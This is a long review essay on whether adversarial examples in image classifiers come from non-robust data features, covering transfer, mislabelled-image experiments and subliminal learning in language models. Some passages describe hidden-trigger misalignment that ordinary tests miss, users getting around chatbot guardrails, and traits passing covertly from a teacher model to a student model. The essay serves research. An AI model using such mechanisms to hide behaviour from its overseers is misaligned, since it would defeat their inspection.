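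The two findings are less independent than they appear. Random noise has a participation ratio near 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to where it began, so the samples are still nearly random noise and keep that ratio. A high ratio is therefore partly another sign that the region is close to the starting points. The region has 3,072 dimensions in the strict geometric sense even for a robust network, because confidence varies continuously and any small enough change to a sample keeps it inside the region. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread. The correlation across the 18 networks therefore does not show that high dimensionality causes vulnerability.

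Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features cannot be the only cause, because robust networks shrink the whole region instead of just ignoring particular features. This argument has some merit, because a network that ignores a direction does not change its confidence along it, and its region should therefore extend further in that direction.

### Transfer and mislabelled images

The dimensionality account does not explain transfer. If every network's "cat" region comes close to every image, each network makes errors near each image, but two networks need not make the same errors. The account also does not explain why a network trained on dogs labelled "cat" would learn to recognise real cats.

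Superposition can explain transfer if separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way, and Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their synthetic task. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. The more strongly the inputs are correlated, the fewer good arrangements there are. One network's arrangement may be a rotated copy of another's, but rotation leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the same perturbation is optimal for both. Transfer between networks trained from different random starting weights rose accordingly:

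| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Across all classes | 98% |

On this account, the data determine whether attacks transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues had claimed, but through their effect on the layout of the features. The account could also fit both kinds of perturbation that Nakkiran described. An attack transfers when the data fix the layout, but when the data leave it open, the attack exploits a layout that one network happened to learn and fails on others. The vision transformers partly supported the account, because networks with different starting weights had similar patterns of interference, with related classes such as "cat" and "dog" closer together. However, the transfer rates come from the synthetic task, in which all the networks had the same simple design, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had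 found transfer between quite different architectures.

The result with mislabelled images is harder for this view to explain, because unrelated features that merely overlap with "cat" inside one network would not help a new network recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this.

The strongest attack on a readout changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target feature, so it changes the target most. In the toy two-neuron layer, it changes feature 1 by twice as much as either of the others. In the toy case of 100 features in 20 dimensions, the target accounts for about a fifth of the perturbation's squared length, and the rest is spread over the other 99 features. A new network could learn the right association from that fifth. If it did, it would succeed on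 real photographs because the perturbation contains a small amount of the target feature, which is what Ilyas and colleagues had proposed. Interference would then explain only why such a small amount was enough to fool the first network.

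## How alignment writers read the claim

The MIT group used the language of alignment from the start, though in a narrower sense than AI safety researchers, who use the word for getting an AI system to do what people want. In the 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues used "misalignment" for the mismatch between the distance measure people choose for limiting a perturbation and the one that follows from the data. Three months later, Engstrom and colleagues used the term more broadly, telling a critic that "the focus of our work is human-alignment", meaning whether models rely on patterns that people can perceive. They wrote that developers have to make sure models "learn the right features" as well as fix bugs. In the 2019 paper, that means building "human priors", or preferences for the features people use, into training.

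### The planet Erm

In a blog post about the paper, Ilyas and colleagues explain the need for such priors with a story about blind aliens called Nets, who live on the planet Erm. A Net's rank in society depends on how accurately it sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories, though neither the images nor the categories mean anything to the Nets. They discover and name patterns that predict the categories, such as the GAB, which indicates a "4". The Nets then find a human paper on adversarial examples, with a figure that shows a "2", a GAB, and the sum of the two. To a Net, the sum is obviously a "4", so they cannot understand why the humans think it should get the same label as the "2".

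In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Mądry makes the same point by renaming the classes "tap" and "toc". Someone who has never seen a cat or a dog has no reason to care more about the ears than about a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. He calls the human and machine approaches "equally valid classification methods". Santurkar (2020), in a tutorial with the same title, likewise attributes much of the brittleness of models to their solving the task "quite differently from humans".

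Mądry then turns to visible patterns. One skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A network that read chest X-rays detected where each one had been taken and adjusted its predictions accordingly. He presents robust training as a way to control which correlations a model picks up, but the ruler is an awkward case. A perturbation too small to notice cannot remove a ruler from a photograph, so the ruler would probably count as a robust feature by the 2019 definition, and adversarial training with small perturbations would not stop the network from using it. The ruler resembles the faint texture only in that it predicts the label and the designers did not have it in mind.

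### From a predictive pattern to a proxy

Alignment writers are mostly interested in this broader point. The argument they draw on has four steps.

1. The training objective rewarded accuracy on labelled images.
2. The designers also assumed that the network would recognise a frog by the cues people use, such as its legs and eyes.
3. Training did not enforce this assumption, because the loss is the same whichever cues produce the right answer.
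4. The data contained other cues that predicted the labels about as well, and the network came to rely on them.

The argument becomes a claim about learned proxies at step 4. The first three steps would also hold for a network that learned only legs and eyes. Step 4 adds that the network relies on something else, which correlated with frogs in the training images but may not in other images. In an adversarial example, the image has a texture that the network associates with frogs, but the animal is still a dog.

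The word "proxy" also depends on step 2, because a proxy has to stand in for something. The Nets never assumed that a "4" should have a particular shape, so to them a GAB is just good evidence of a "4".

Ordinary testing cannot reveal the substitution. Held-out photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so the texture and the frog still occur together in them. Alignment writers worry that the same substitution might occur in a system trained to judge whether an action is good. The 2019 experiments on photographs do not test this extension.

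### What Shah endorsed

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, covered the paper and six of the *Distill* comments in issue 62 of his *Alignment Newsletter* in August 2019. He gave his opinions separately from his summaries. In *AI alignment reading group*, a notice for a discussion at Oregon State University, Turner referred readers to that issue for the counterarguments.

He wrote of the main claim, "I buy this hypothesis," and thought it explained both why adversarial examples occur and why they transfer. He also described himself as more bullish about the paper's claims than its authors. He agreed with Nakkiran that overfitting produces bugs, but expected bugs to become less common with large, varied datasets because networks usually do not overfit on them. He thought adversarial examples would persist anyway, because "the features that models use are not the ones that humans use".

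Later evidence supports only part of this. Crawford and colleagues found many apparent bugs on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, but that dataset is small by current standards, so Shah's prediction could still hold for larger ones.

Shah agreed most strongly with a comment by Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, who saw the paper's results as a consequence of a more general principle that models fail under changed conditions because they rely on superficial correlations in the data. Shah suggested "fragile correlation" as a better term, meaning a real correlation that holds on the test set but fails on data from elsewhere. A fragile correlation is close to the idea of a proxy, and the term would cover both the ruler and the texture.

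Shah reported Gilmer and Hendrycks's evidence without assessing it. One study had found that a network could exceed 50% accuracy using only fine detail that looks uniformly grey to people. Another had found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to fog in the image. The fog result fits Shah's remark on a different comment, that he would expect a model that avoids features fragile to small perturbations to use features that are fragile in some other way. If he is right, training a network not to use one proxy may lead it to use another.

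In his opinions on the paper and the comments, Shah discusses classifiers and changes in the data. He did not use these opinions to argue that AI systems will learn the wrong goals.

### Casper's verdict and the limits of interpretability

Stephen Casper reviewed the evidence in 2023 as part of a series of posts on interpretability research. He compared a world in which adversarial examples are bugs with one in which they are features and went through seven "exhibits".

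| Exhibit | How the bug view could explain it | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that make networks robust also tend to make them interpretable, and the reverse | Both are effects of regularisation (discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely) | Inconclusive |
| Adversarial examples transfer | Networks trained on the same task make the same mistakes, like students who misunderstood the same lesson | Inconclusive |
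| Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images | It is a form of regularisation | Inconclusive |
| Networks learn from mislabelled adversarial images | With difficulty | Strong evidence for features |
| Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network and teach others almost nothing | They are bugs | Neither view is fully right, but somewhat favours features |
| Toy networks with more superposition are easier to fool | Interference between features causes the errors | Moderate evidence for features |
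| A mathematical approximation of wide networks reveals useful features that people cannot interpret | Real networks may not use those features | Weak evidence for features |

Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel machines, which are simpler models that classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. In 2022, Tsilivis and Kempe used this approximation to calculate useful but uninterpretable features from the dataset and the kernel (the similarity measure), without studying any particular trained network. Their result supports the idea that such features exist in the data, but a separate argument is needed to show that networks learn them.

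Casper opens the discussion with the summary "Definitively, they are features", but a few paragraphs later he says the truth is somewhere in between, though closer to features. The second statement fits his seven exhibits better, since he calls only one of them strong evidence. Two of the others have also weakened since 2023. He favoured features in Nakkiran's case because bugs did not seem to appear unless an attacker looked for them, but the results of Crawford and colleagues contradict this. On superposition, he had suspected that the number of features was the real cause, but Stevinson and colleagues have since shown that overlap alone can be enough in a toy network. The mislabelled-image experiment still provides most of the support for the features view.

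Casper was mainly interested in what this means for people who try to understand networks' internals. He worried about what he called insidious misalignment, in which a network contains mechanisms for harmful behaviour but the inputs that trigger it are hard to find during training. Ordinary tests would miss it, so researchers would have to examine the network's internals or search deliberately for the triggers. Much of the work on internals relies on a person looking at part of a network and recognising what it does. If the network uses patterns that mean nothing to people, that person may never fully succeed.

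Casper left open whether a full explanation is possible, but thought it probably could not use features people grasp intuitively. He therefore recommended relying less on human-led analysis of trained networks and working more on networks that are robust and interpretable by design. Ilyas and colleagues had already argued that explanations require changes to training. Casper applied the point to safety inspections, where an explanation that omits the unfamiliar features could omit the dangerous part. He claimed that such features exist in vision "at least", so his warning is less well supported for language models.

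Casper also saw the result as a sign of a fairly fundamental tradeoff of performance against robustness and interpretability. This goes further than the 2019 paper, which describes a dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Davis and the shape of a learned concept

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis is more concerned with the concept a network has learned than with whether anyone can explain it. He warns that people may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. He thinks this matters even if nobody attacks the network, because it shows that the network's makers do not understand what they have built.

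Davis compares a trained network to a program hastily written to pass a set of tests, which will probably have bugs in whatever the tests do not cover. On this view, gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, is "too dumb" to find the intended concept. But hastily written programs are unlikely to share the same bug, and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, gradient descent is instead "too smart". It found a legitimate way to pass the tests, and the people who wrote them are at fault because the tests did not capture what they wanted.

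He leaves some room for the first explanation. In Gilmer and colleagues' sphere experiments, every point is at one of two distances from the centre. A person would not need a million examples to notice this, but one network trained on that many learned an ellipsoid as its boundary. It was almost perfectly accurate, even though most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length.

The "squiggles" come from a 2018 exchange between the AI alignment writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions with strange exceptions that a powerful intelligence could find. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive method that avoided them by the time people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, and he thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and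 data to classify every perturbed image correctly than to classify most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano because of two results. In the first, Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy held up until the L2 budget reached about 4, and by then the attack was making changes a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to produce a 7 or a 4.

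The second result comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who adversarially trained networks on larger photographs and then attacked them with L2 budgets of up to 30 (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130). Perturbations that changed the networks' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of size 30 had no effect on people.

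Both experiments support the idea that adversarial training moves a network's concepts closer to human ones. They are weaker evidence on Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerned exceptions a powerful search could find. Davis notes that Mądry and colleagues warned of attacks their method might not stop, and that some of the altered digits still contain meaningless speckles. In the comments, one reader objected that adversarial training treats symptoms. Adversarial training requires developers to specify in advance what an attacker may do and to know the correct answer for every altered input. With photographs, they can assume that a tiny change doesn't change the label. The reader saw no equivalent rule for judging how good an unfamiliar state of the world is.

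Davis and Casper accept much the same explanation of adversarial examples but react to it differently. Davis finds it encouraging because, if a network is using real patterns in the data, a better training objective could steer it away from them. Casper considers networks that already rely on those patterns and the people who have to inspect them. Their practical advice is compatible, since Casper also cites evidence that adversarial training makes a network's internals easier to interpret.

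### Fort and the worst case

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Stanislav Fort called adversarial attacks in computer vision a "baby version" of general AI alignment. He argued that in both cases people are trying to convey something they cannot write down. People cannot state the rule their brains use to recognise a tortoise, so developers give the machine labelled examples. People would have to convey their values and preferences indirectly too.

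On average this works very well for vision, even on noisy images. But a tiny deliberate change to an image can make a network that classified it as a tortoise with 80% confidence classify it as a tank with 99.999% confidence.

Fort explains the contrast by the size of the space of images, which is so large that failures can be extremely numerous and still too rare for random testing to find. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10^3780 different images. If only one in 10^100 of them fooled the network, about 10^3680 such images would exist, but a random search would have almost no chance of finding one. An attacker who follows the gradient may need only a few steps to find one.

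A test on a fixed set of images measures average behaviour, so Fort wants evaluations in which someone searches for failures. He expects general AI systems to have rare failures of the same kind, and compares adversarial training to the safety guardrails on chatbots, which users routinely get around. He thinks both patch bad behaviours one at a time, and that there are far too many to list. He quotes Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks, who told a 2024 workshop on AI safety that his field "wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

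Fort and Davis therefore disagree about the remedy. Davis sees adversarial training as a possible route to human-like concepts, while Fort thinks it is too brute-force to scale and looks to biology for alternatives. Davis has the better evidence on whether adversarial training does more than remove the particular failures that came up in training. If it only removed those failures, the attacks of Gaziv and colleagues should not have produced changes that people recognise at perturbation budgets well beyond those used in training.

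In a March 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". The paper develops Fort's earlier argument, so it is not independent support for it. They warn that good behaviour across all possible combinations of text and images may be even harder to achieve than correct perception of images, which researchers have failed to achieve in over a decade. They also expect that a huge number of gibberish sequences would lead a language model to produce any given next word, but they propose this as a direction for research and did not test it.

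Fort's argument depends less on the 2019 result than the others do. Even if all of a network's failures were bugs, the network would still be right on average and wrong wherever an attacker looked for errors. Davis's worry about alien concepts would still apply too, because the set of images that the network calls "bird" would be just as strange. Shah's argument, however, requires the fragile correlations to be real, and Casper's warning about interpretability is strongest if the unfamiliar patterns contribute to the network's ordinary accuracy. If they did not, an inspector could in principle understand how the network recognises birds without understanding how it fails.

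The writers would also measure progress differently. Salvatore and colleagues sampled recognisable animals from one robust CIFAR-10 network, which would encourage a writer interested in human-like concepts. A writer worried about the worst case would point out that the network still gets 29% of test images wrong under attack.

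## What a network learns from mislabelled adversarial images

In the shifted-label experiment, every training photograph had the wrong label, yet the new network classified 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Critics accepted the figure but disagreed about what the network had learned. There are three candidates:

- **Hidden patterns.** The attack adds a texture that ordinary photographs of frogs also contain but people cannot see, and the new network learns it. This is the claim Ilyas and colleagues made.
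- **Faint visible features.** The attack makes the image very slightly more frog-like, in ways that people would recognise if the change were stronger.
- **A copied decision rule.** Each perturbed image, paired with its label, records one answer from the first network. A new network that fits enough of these answers may come to agree with the first network elsewhere, including on real photographs.

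It is hard to tell whether a second network has copied the first or learned hidden patterns in the data. The first network classifies well because it responds to patterns that predict the label, so a copy of it would also classify well. The two explanations can be distinguished if the first network has memorised random labels, because the second network could still copy its rule but would have no useful pattern in the data to learn.

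### Faint traces of visible features

In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a classifier can learn a robust feature from randomly labelled images after only a small attack. The feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, a linear classifier fitted to the images by least squares gives it a weight of about 0.1, and so answers "cat" whenever the feature is positive. These answers match only half of the training labels, because half of the cats are labelled "dog" and half of the dogs "cat", but they are always correct on unaltered photographs.

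The trace therefore only needs the right sign, which a network can find easily because chance correlations among 50,000 images are around 0.004, far below 0.1. High accuracy on real photographs does not mean the trace was strong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy such traces could provide in the CIFAR-10 datasets.

1. He took a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, one for each class.
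2. He checked by calculation that these sums were robust to L2 perturbations of up to 0.25. No attack was necessary, because a perturbation of that length can change a weighted sum by at most 0.25 times the length of its weight vector.
3. He trained a new linear classifier on the random-label dataset (D_rand), giving it only the ten sums for each image, and did the same with the shifted-label dataset (D_det).
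4. He tested both classifiers on real photographs.

The classifier trained on D_rand reached 23.5% accuracy, against 10% for chance. A deep network trained on D_rand had scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so ten simple robust features can supply about a quarter of its accuracy above chance. Goh gave the deep network's accuracy as 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. He called his result a weak lower bound, because features from a robust deep network might supply more. The result also measures only what was available in the images, and the deep network may have used something else.

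The classifier trained on D_det scored 6.8%, below chance, because the images' robust features still matched their original classes. Goh found no evidence of leakage in D_det and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy gained by training on it. His features were certified as robust only up to 0.25, half the attack's budget, but the low score indicates that the full attack did not reverse them either.

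*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that perturbations contain features people can identify and that a network trained on mislabelled images learns those features. The shifted labels in D_det are hard to reconcile with this proposal, because faint traces of frog appear on dogs labelled "frog", while whole frogs are labelled "horse". A network that treated the faint and full versions as one feature would mostly learn to call frogs "horses". The proposal can work only if the traces are recognisable to people yet differ from a frog's robust features. They would then be non-robust features, which is compatible with the 2019 account of the experiment.

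### Learning from ordinary mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, after which it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly. He then ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled photographs classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

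Wallace described this as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. He argued that the labels reveal information about the first network, and that training on mislabelled adversarial examples is a special case of learning from a network's errors.

Distillation can even work with images from an unrelated task. Wallace trained a small network to classify MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs. It labelled one dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these images and labels classified 91.0% of real MNIST digits correctly. The figure rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images to match the mean and variance of MNIST.

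Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network distils features. It cannot be copying the first network's weights, because the 2019 result also holds when the two networks have different architectures. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass as "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns that green indicates "frog", which is often correct on real photographs.

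This reply explains Wallace's CIFAR-10 result well, but it also shows why that result is a poor comparison for D_det. When a network makes an ordinary mistake, the image often resembles the class it chose, so visible features can help the new network. In D_det, relying on visible features would lead the new network to the wrong answer. Wallace showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but learning from D_det may still depend on them.

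Another of his examples is harder to describe as learning features. He placed 32 random points in a unit square, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's answer, and trained a second network on the moved points with the new, wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. The original labels were random, so no pattern in the positions could predict them, and the second network had therefore recovered part of a rule that the first had memorised.

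This was a single small example, and it may not extend to photographs. The 32 squares within reach of the attack have a combined area of about 1.8, in a space of area 1, so the moved points can trace the first network's boundary closely. In 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 images cannot cover the space this densely. Engstrom and colleagues argued that a few points labelled by a linear classifier are enough to reconstruct it, but that the same need not hold for a deep network, because it can represent so many functions. They cited earlier work that failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

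They also pointed to the dataset that Nakkiran built from non-transferable perturbations. Its labels are the attacked network's predictions, as in D_det, but new networks learned almost nothing useful from it. Agreement with the first network is therefore not enough to explain the 2019 result. An explanation based on copying also has to account for why a new network can learn the first network's rule from only some of its predictions. Hidden patterns would explain this, since new networks should learn only from perturbations that contain patterns from the data.

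### A theory in which random labels are enough

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that simple networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. Their networks have one hidden layer and distinguish two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The training images must be nearly at right angles to one another, and training continues indefinitely. Under these conditions, earlier work had shown that the network decides by the sign of w · z, where z is the input and

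w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ.

Here xₙ is a training image, yₙ its label and λₙ a positive weight. An attack on this boundary moves an image along w or against it, depending on the target class. Each perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

Suppose the training set consists of three points, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the labels +1, +1 and −1. A linear classifier that weights the points equally has the weight vector w = (1, 1, −1). Every perturbation towards the class +1 is a small multiple of (1, 1, −1), and every perturbation towards −1 is a small multiple of (−1, −1, 1). A second linear classifier trained on these perturbations alone learns the direction (1, 1, −1) and gives all three original points their original labels, even if those labels were arbitrary.

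When the attack is applied to real training images, the second network's score for an input z has two parts:

score = (effect of the mislabelled images) + ε · (w · z)/‖w‖.

The second part always has the same sign as the first network's answer. If the target labels are random, the contributions to the first part mostly cancel, and with enough images the second part dominates for most inputs. The exceptions are inputs that closely match a few training images but are not weakly correlated with many others.

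To test the theory, Kumano and colleagues used data with no features to find. They trained a network on images of random noise with random labels, attacked it, and added the resulting perturbations to 10,000 new noise images. They then trained a second network on the perturbed noise and tested it on the first network's training images.

| Numbers per image | Accuracy with perturbations | Accuracy without perturbations |
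|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 49% |
| 500 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

This result is the clearest evidence that one network can copy another by learning from adversarial perturbations that contain no predictive features. The 99% measures how well the second network recovered labels the first had memorised. Neither network could predict the labels of new noise images, because those labels would also be random.

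Kumano and colleagues present their work as support for the features view, but by "class features" they mean the labelled training images that make up the perturbation. They explicitly do not address whether those features are robust. With photographs of frogs, the weighted sum would contain patterns that frogs share, so the theory is compatible with hidden patterns. The network can still succeed on new photographs only if the copied rule predicts their labels.

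The theory also differs from the 2019 experiment more than the similar set-up suggests. The proof requires the images to be nearly at right angles to one another, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with 3,072 numbers each, cannot all meet that condition. The theory limits the attack to smaller perturbations than researchers normally use. Its main theorem on natural images covers random labels. For labels swapped between two classes, which are closer to D_det, the researchers also assumed that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

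Later in 2024, the same researchers removed several of these restrictions in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. The newer theory covers any data distribution, an ordinary one-step gradient attack and perturbations of any size, but it needs a very wide hidden layer. The required width grows with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, although around 100 neurons were enough in their tests on synthetic data. In a network this wide, each neuron barely changes during training, which makes the result of training much easier to calculate.

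A perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on those that resemble the image under attack. The main theorem of Kumano and colleagues shows that the two networks return the same answer for an input if it is far enough from both decision boundaries and the leading terms of the networks' scores have the same sign. The first network's answer does not have to be correct. The two networks start from independent random weights, so in this theory copying does not depend on a shared starting point.

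Their first paper also reports experiments on real datasets with deeper networks. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images after training on L2 perturbations. Random labels came from the nine classes other than the image's original class.

| Dataset | Real images, random labels | Real images, shifted labels | Noise images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
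| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

Noise images contain no leftover visible features, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph. The accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about three times chance, therefore shows that the perturbations contain information useful for classification. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure gave chance accuracy. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn anything that transfers. The near-perfect copying in their artificial test did not occur with a deep network and colour photographs.

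The drop in accuracy from random to shifted labels fits Goh's warning that D_rand lets robust features leak. On MNIST, training on images from L-infinity attacks gave 89.1% accuracy with random labels but only 10.3%, about chance, with shifted labels. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because shifted labels also let a network fit the training set using visible shapes alone.

### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

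In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a similar puzzle in language models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them.

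In subliminal learning, as in the 2019 experiment, a second model learns something from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief and colleagues list Ilyas and colleagues' paper among earlier work on entangled representations but do not compare the experiments in detail. A blog post, *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), compares the effect to adversarial examples, arguing that superposition may cause both. Its evidence is mixed, because the effect appeared in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 but not in the 9-billion-parameter version, even though the post assumes that superposition increases with scale.

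The original account of subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a student trained on the teacher's outputs then moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's own training. A short calculation shows why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ from the shared starting point. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One gradient step that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of the two changes is

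Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The calculation works for any input, even one unrelated to what the teacher learned. In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a student to match a teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. The student learned to classify MNIST digits without seeing any.

The calculation no longer applies when the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for reasons other than Δ and their derivatives differ too. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models. *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that earlier demonstrations used models with the same architecture and base checkpoint.

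This mechanism cannot explain the 2019 result. Ilyas and colleagues trained their new networks from scratch, and the effect appeared in architectures that could not have shared the source network's weights. If subliminal learning requires shared weights, it could not have occurred in the 2019 experiment.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes that requirement, reporting that the effect does not need the same starting weights, training text, model size or architecture. The study used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. The strength of transfer could change when two models swapped the roles of teacher and student.

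The two 2026 studies also differ on whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a small adjustment to its weights, and the adjustment's "rank" limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning only at some ranks and not when they trained all the weights. With a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, compared with 8.9% before training and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank 32 figure fell to 19.9% when the instruction before the question named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the model being tested. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not need LoRA. The findings may differ because one study used base models and the other mainly chat models, but neither result settles the disagreement.

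Even if shared weights turn out to be unnecessary, subliminal learning would still be better evidence for copying than for hidden patterns. Nief and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that making a model more likely to say "owl" also makes it more likely to output certain numbers, such as "087". That connection would come from how the model represents words, so owls would not need to predict 087 in ordinary text. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also transferred the ability to predict the outputs of a network with random weights. Those outputs are arbitrary, so a student could hardly have learned them from general patterns in text.

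The two experiments also measure success differently. A student that says it loves cats succeeds by resembling its teacher, and there is no correct answer. Ilyas and colleagues compared their new network's answers with the true labels of new photographs. A network could pass that test by copying, but only if the rule it copied relied on something that also predicts the labels of new photographs.

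### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test for copying directly by assigning random wrong labels to a tenth of the first network's training photographs and training it until it had memorised them. They would then build D_det from only the correctly labelled photographs and train a second network, with a different architecture, on it. If the second network repeated the memorised wrong labels more often than a network trained normally on correct labels, it must have copied part of the first network's rule that had no basis in the data. Kumano and colleagues' artificial test follows the same logic, but with noise images and shallow networks.

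If the second network did not repeat the wrong labels, copying would no longer be a meaningfully separate explanation. The network could still be copying the parts of the rule that work on new photographs, but those parts rely on predictive patterns.

To separate hidden patterns from faint visible features, researchers could require the attack to keep the activations of an adversarially trained network almost unchanged while it pushes the first network towards "frog". That would remove most of the faint features that a robust network can detect, including complex ones that Goh's ten weighted sums would miss. If a new network trained on these images with random labels still scored about 63% on CIFAR-10, it would not need those features. A fall to near 10% would suggest that most of the accuracy on D_rand came from leakage, although the restriction might also have weakened the hidden patterns.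 Researchers could help check this by running the same attack with shifted labels, because visible features then lower the new network's accuracy. If accuracy on D_det stayed near 44%, the restriction would probably have left the hidden patterns intact.

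## Whether the features belong to the data or to the training method

The claim that a faint texture predicts "frog" may be about photographs, meaning that the texture is more common in pictures of frogs regardless of who or what is looking. It may instead be about one kind of network, which learns the texture and benefits from it, while a network trained on the same photographs in another way gets little from it. Ilyas and colleagues made the first claim, and they defined a useful feature without reference to a training method. Their evidence was narrower than that claim, because every network in their experiments learned from labelled images.

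If the patterns belong to the data, researchers should be able to find them without attacking a network, and this prediction has held up fairly well. Networks trained by different methods should also be able to use the patterns, but that prediction has not held up well.

### Patterns found without attacking a network

Goh used only pixel statistics to build a useful non-robust feature from the truck and frog photographs in CIFAR-10, by adding many fragile linear components. The components that capture fine detail were individually less useful and less robust, so the predictive value came from combining them. A weak version of the 2019 claim therefore holds even for simple sums of pixels.

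Better evidence about fine detail comes from the study of grey-looking images that Gilmer and Hendrycks cited. Its models were trained and tested on ImageNet photographs put through an extreme filter that kept only the high frequencies, meaning brightness changes over very short distances. They picked the correct label out of 1,000 about half the time. The remaining detail is faint, but people can see it once the contrast is turned up.

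No attacker put this detail into the photographs, so it is a property of the data. The experiment does not show that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses the detail, but a related test suggests that such a network is at least sensitive to it. In that test, adding wave patterns to the images harmed the network's performance only a little at low frequencies and much more at middle and high frequencies.

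Both results fit Gilmer and Hendrycks's principle that models rely on superficial correlations. They view an adversarial example as the worst change to those correlations that an attacker can find within the budget. In the fog result they cited, adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result and said that any other family of useful but incomprehensible features would also support their thesis.

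One argument is that the data contain several sets of usable correlations, and the training method influences which set a network relies on. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives a theoretical example, which assumes that robust features appear in few places in the data and non-robust features appear in many. It proves that ordinary training on such data mainly learns the non-robust features. Adversarial training on the same data strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

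A feature can meet the formal definition of non-robust even if the data contain no fragile signal, because Goh's mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one also meets it. Engstrom and colleagues excluded such mixtures with the shifted-label experiment. That experiment does not show whether the features depend on the training method, because one supervised network (one trained on labelled images) created the perturbations and another supervised network learned from them.

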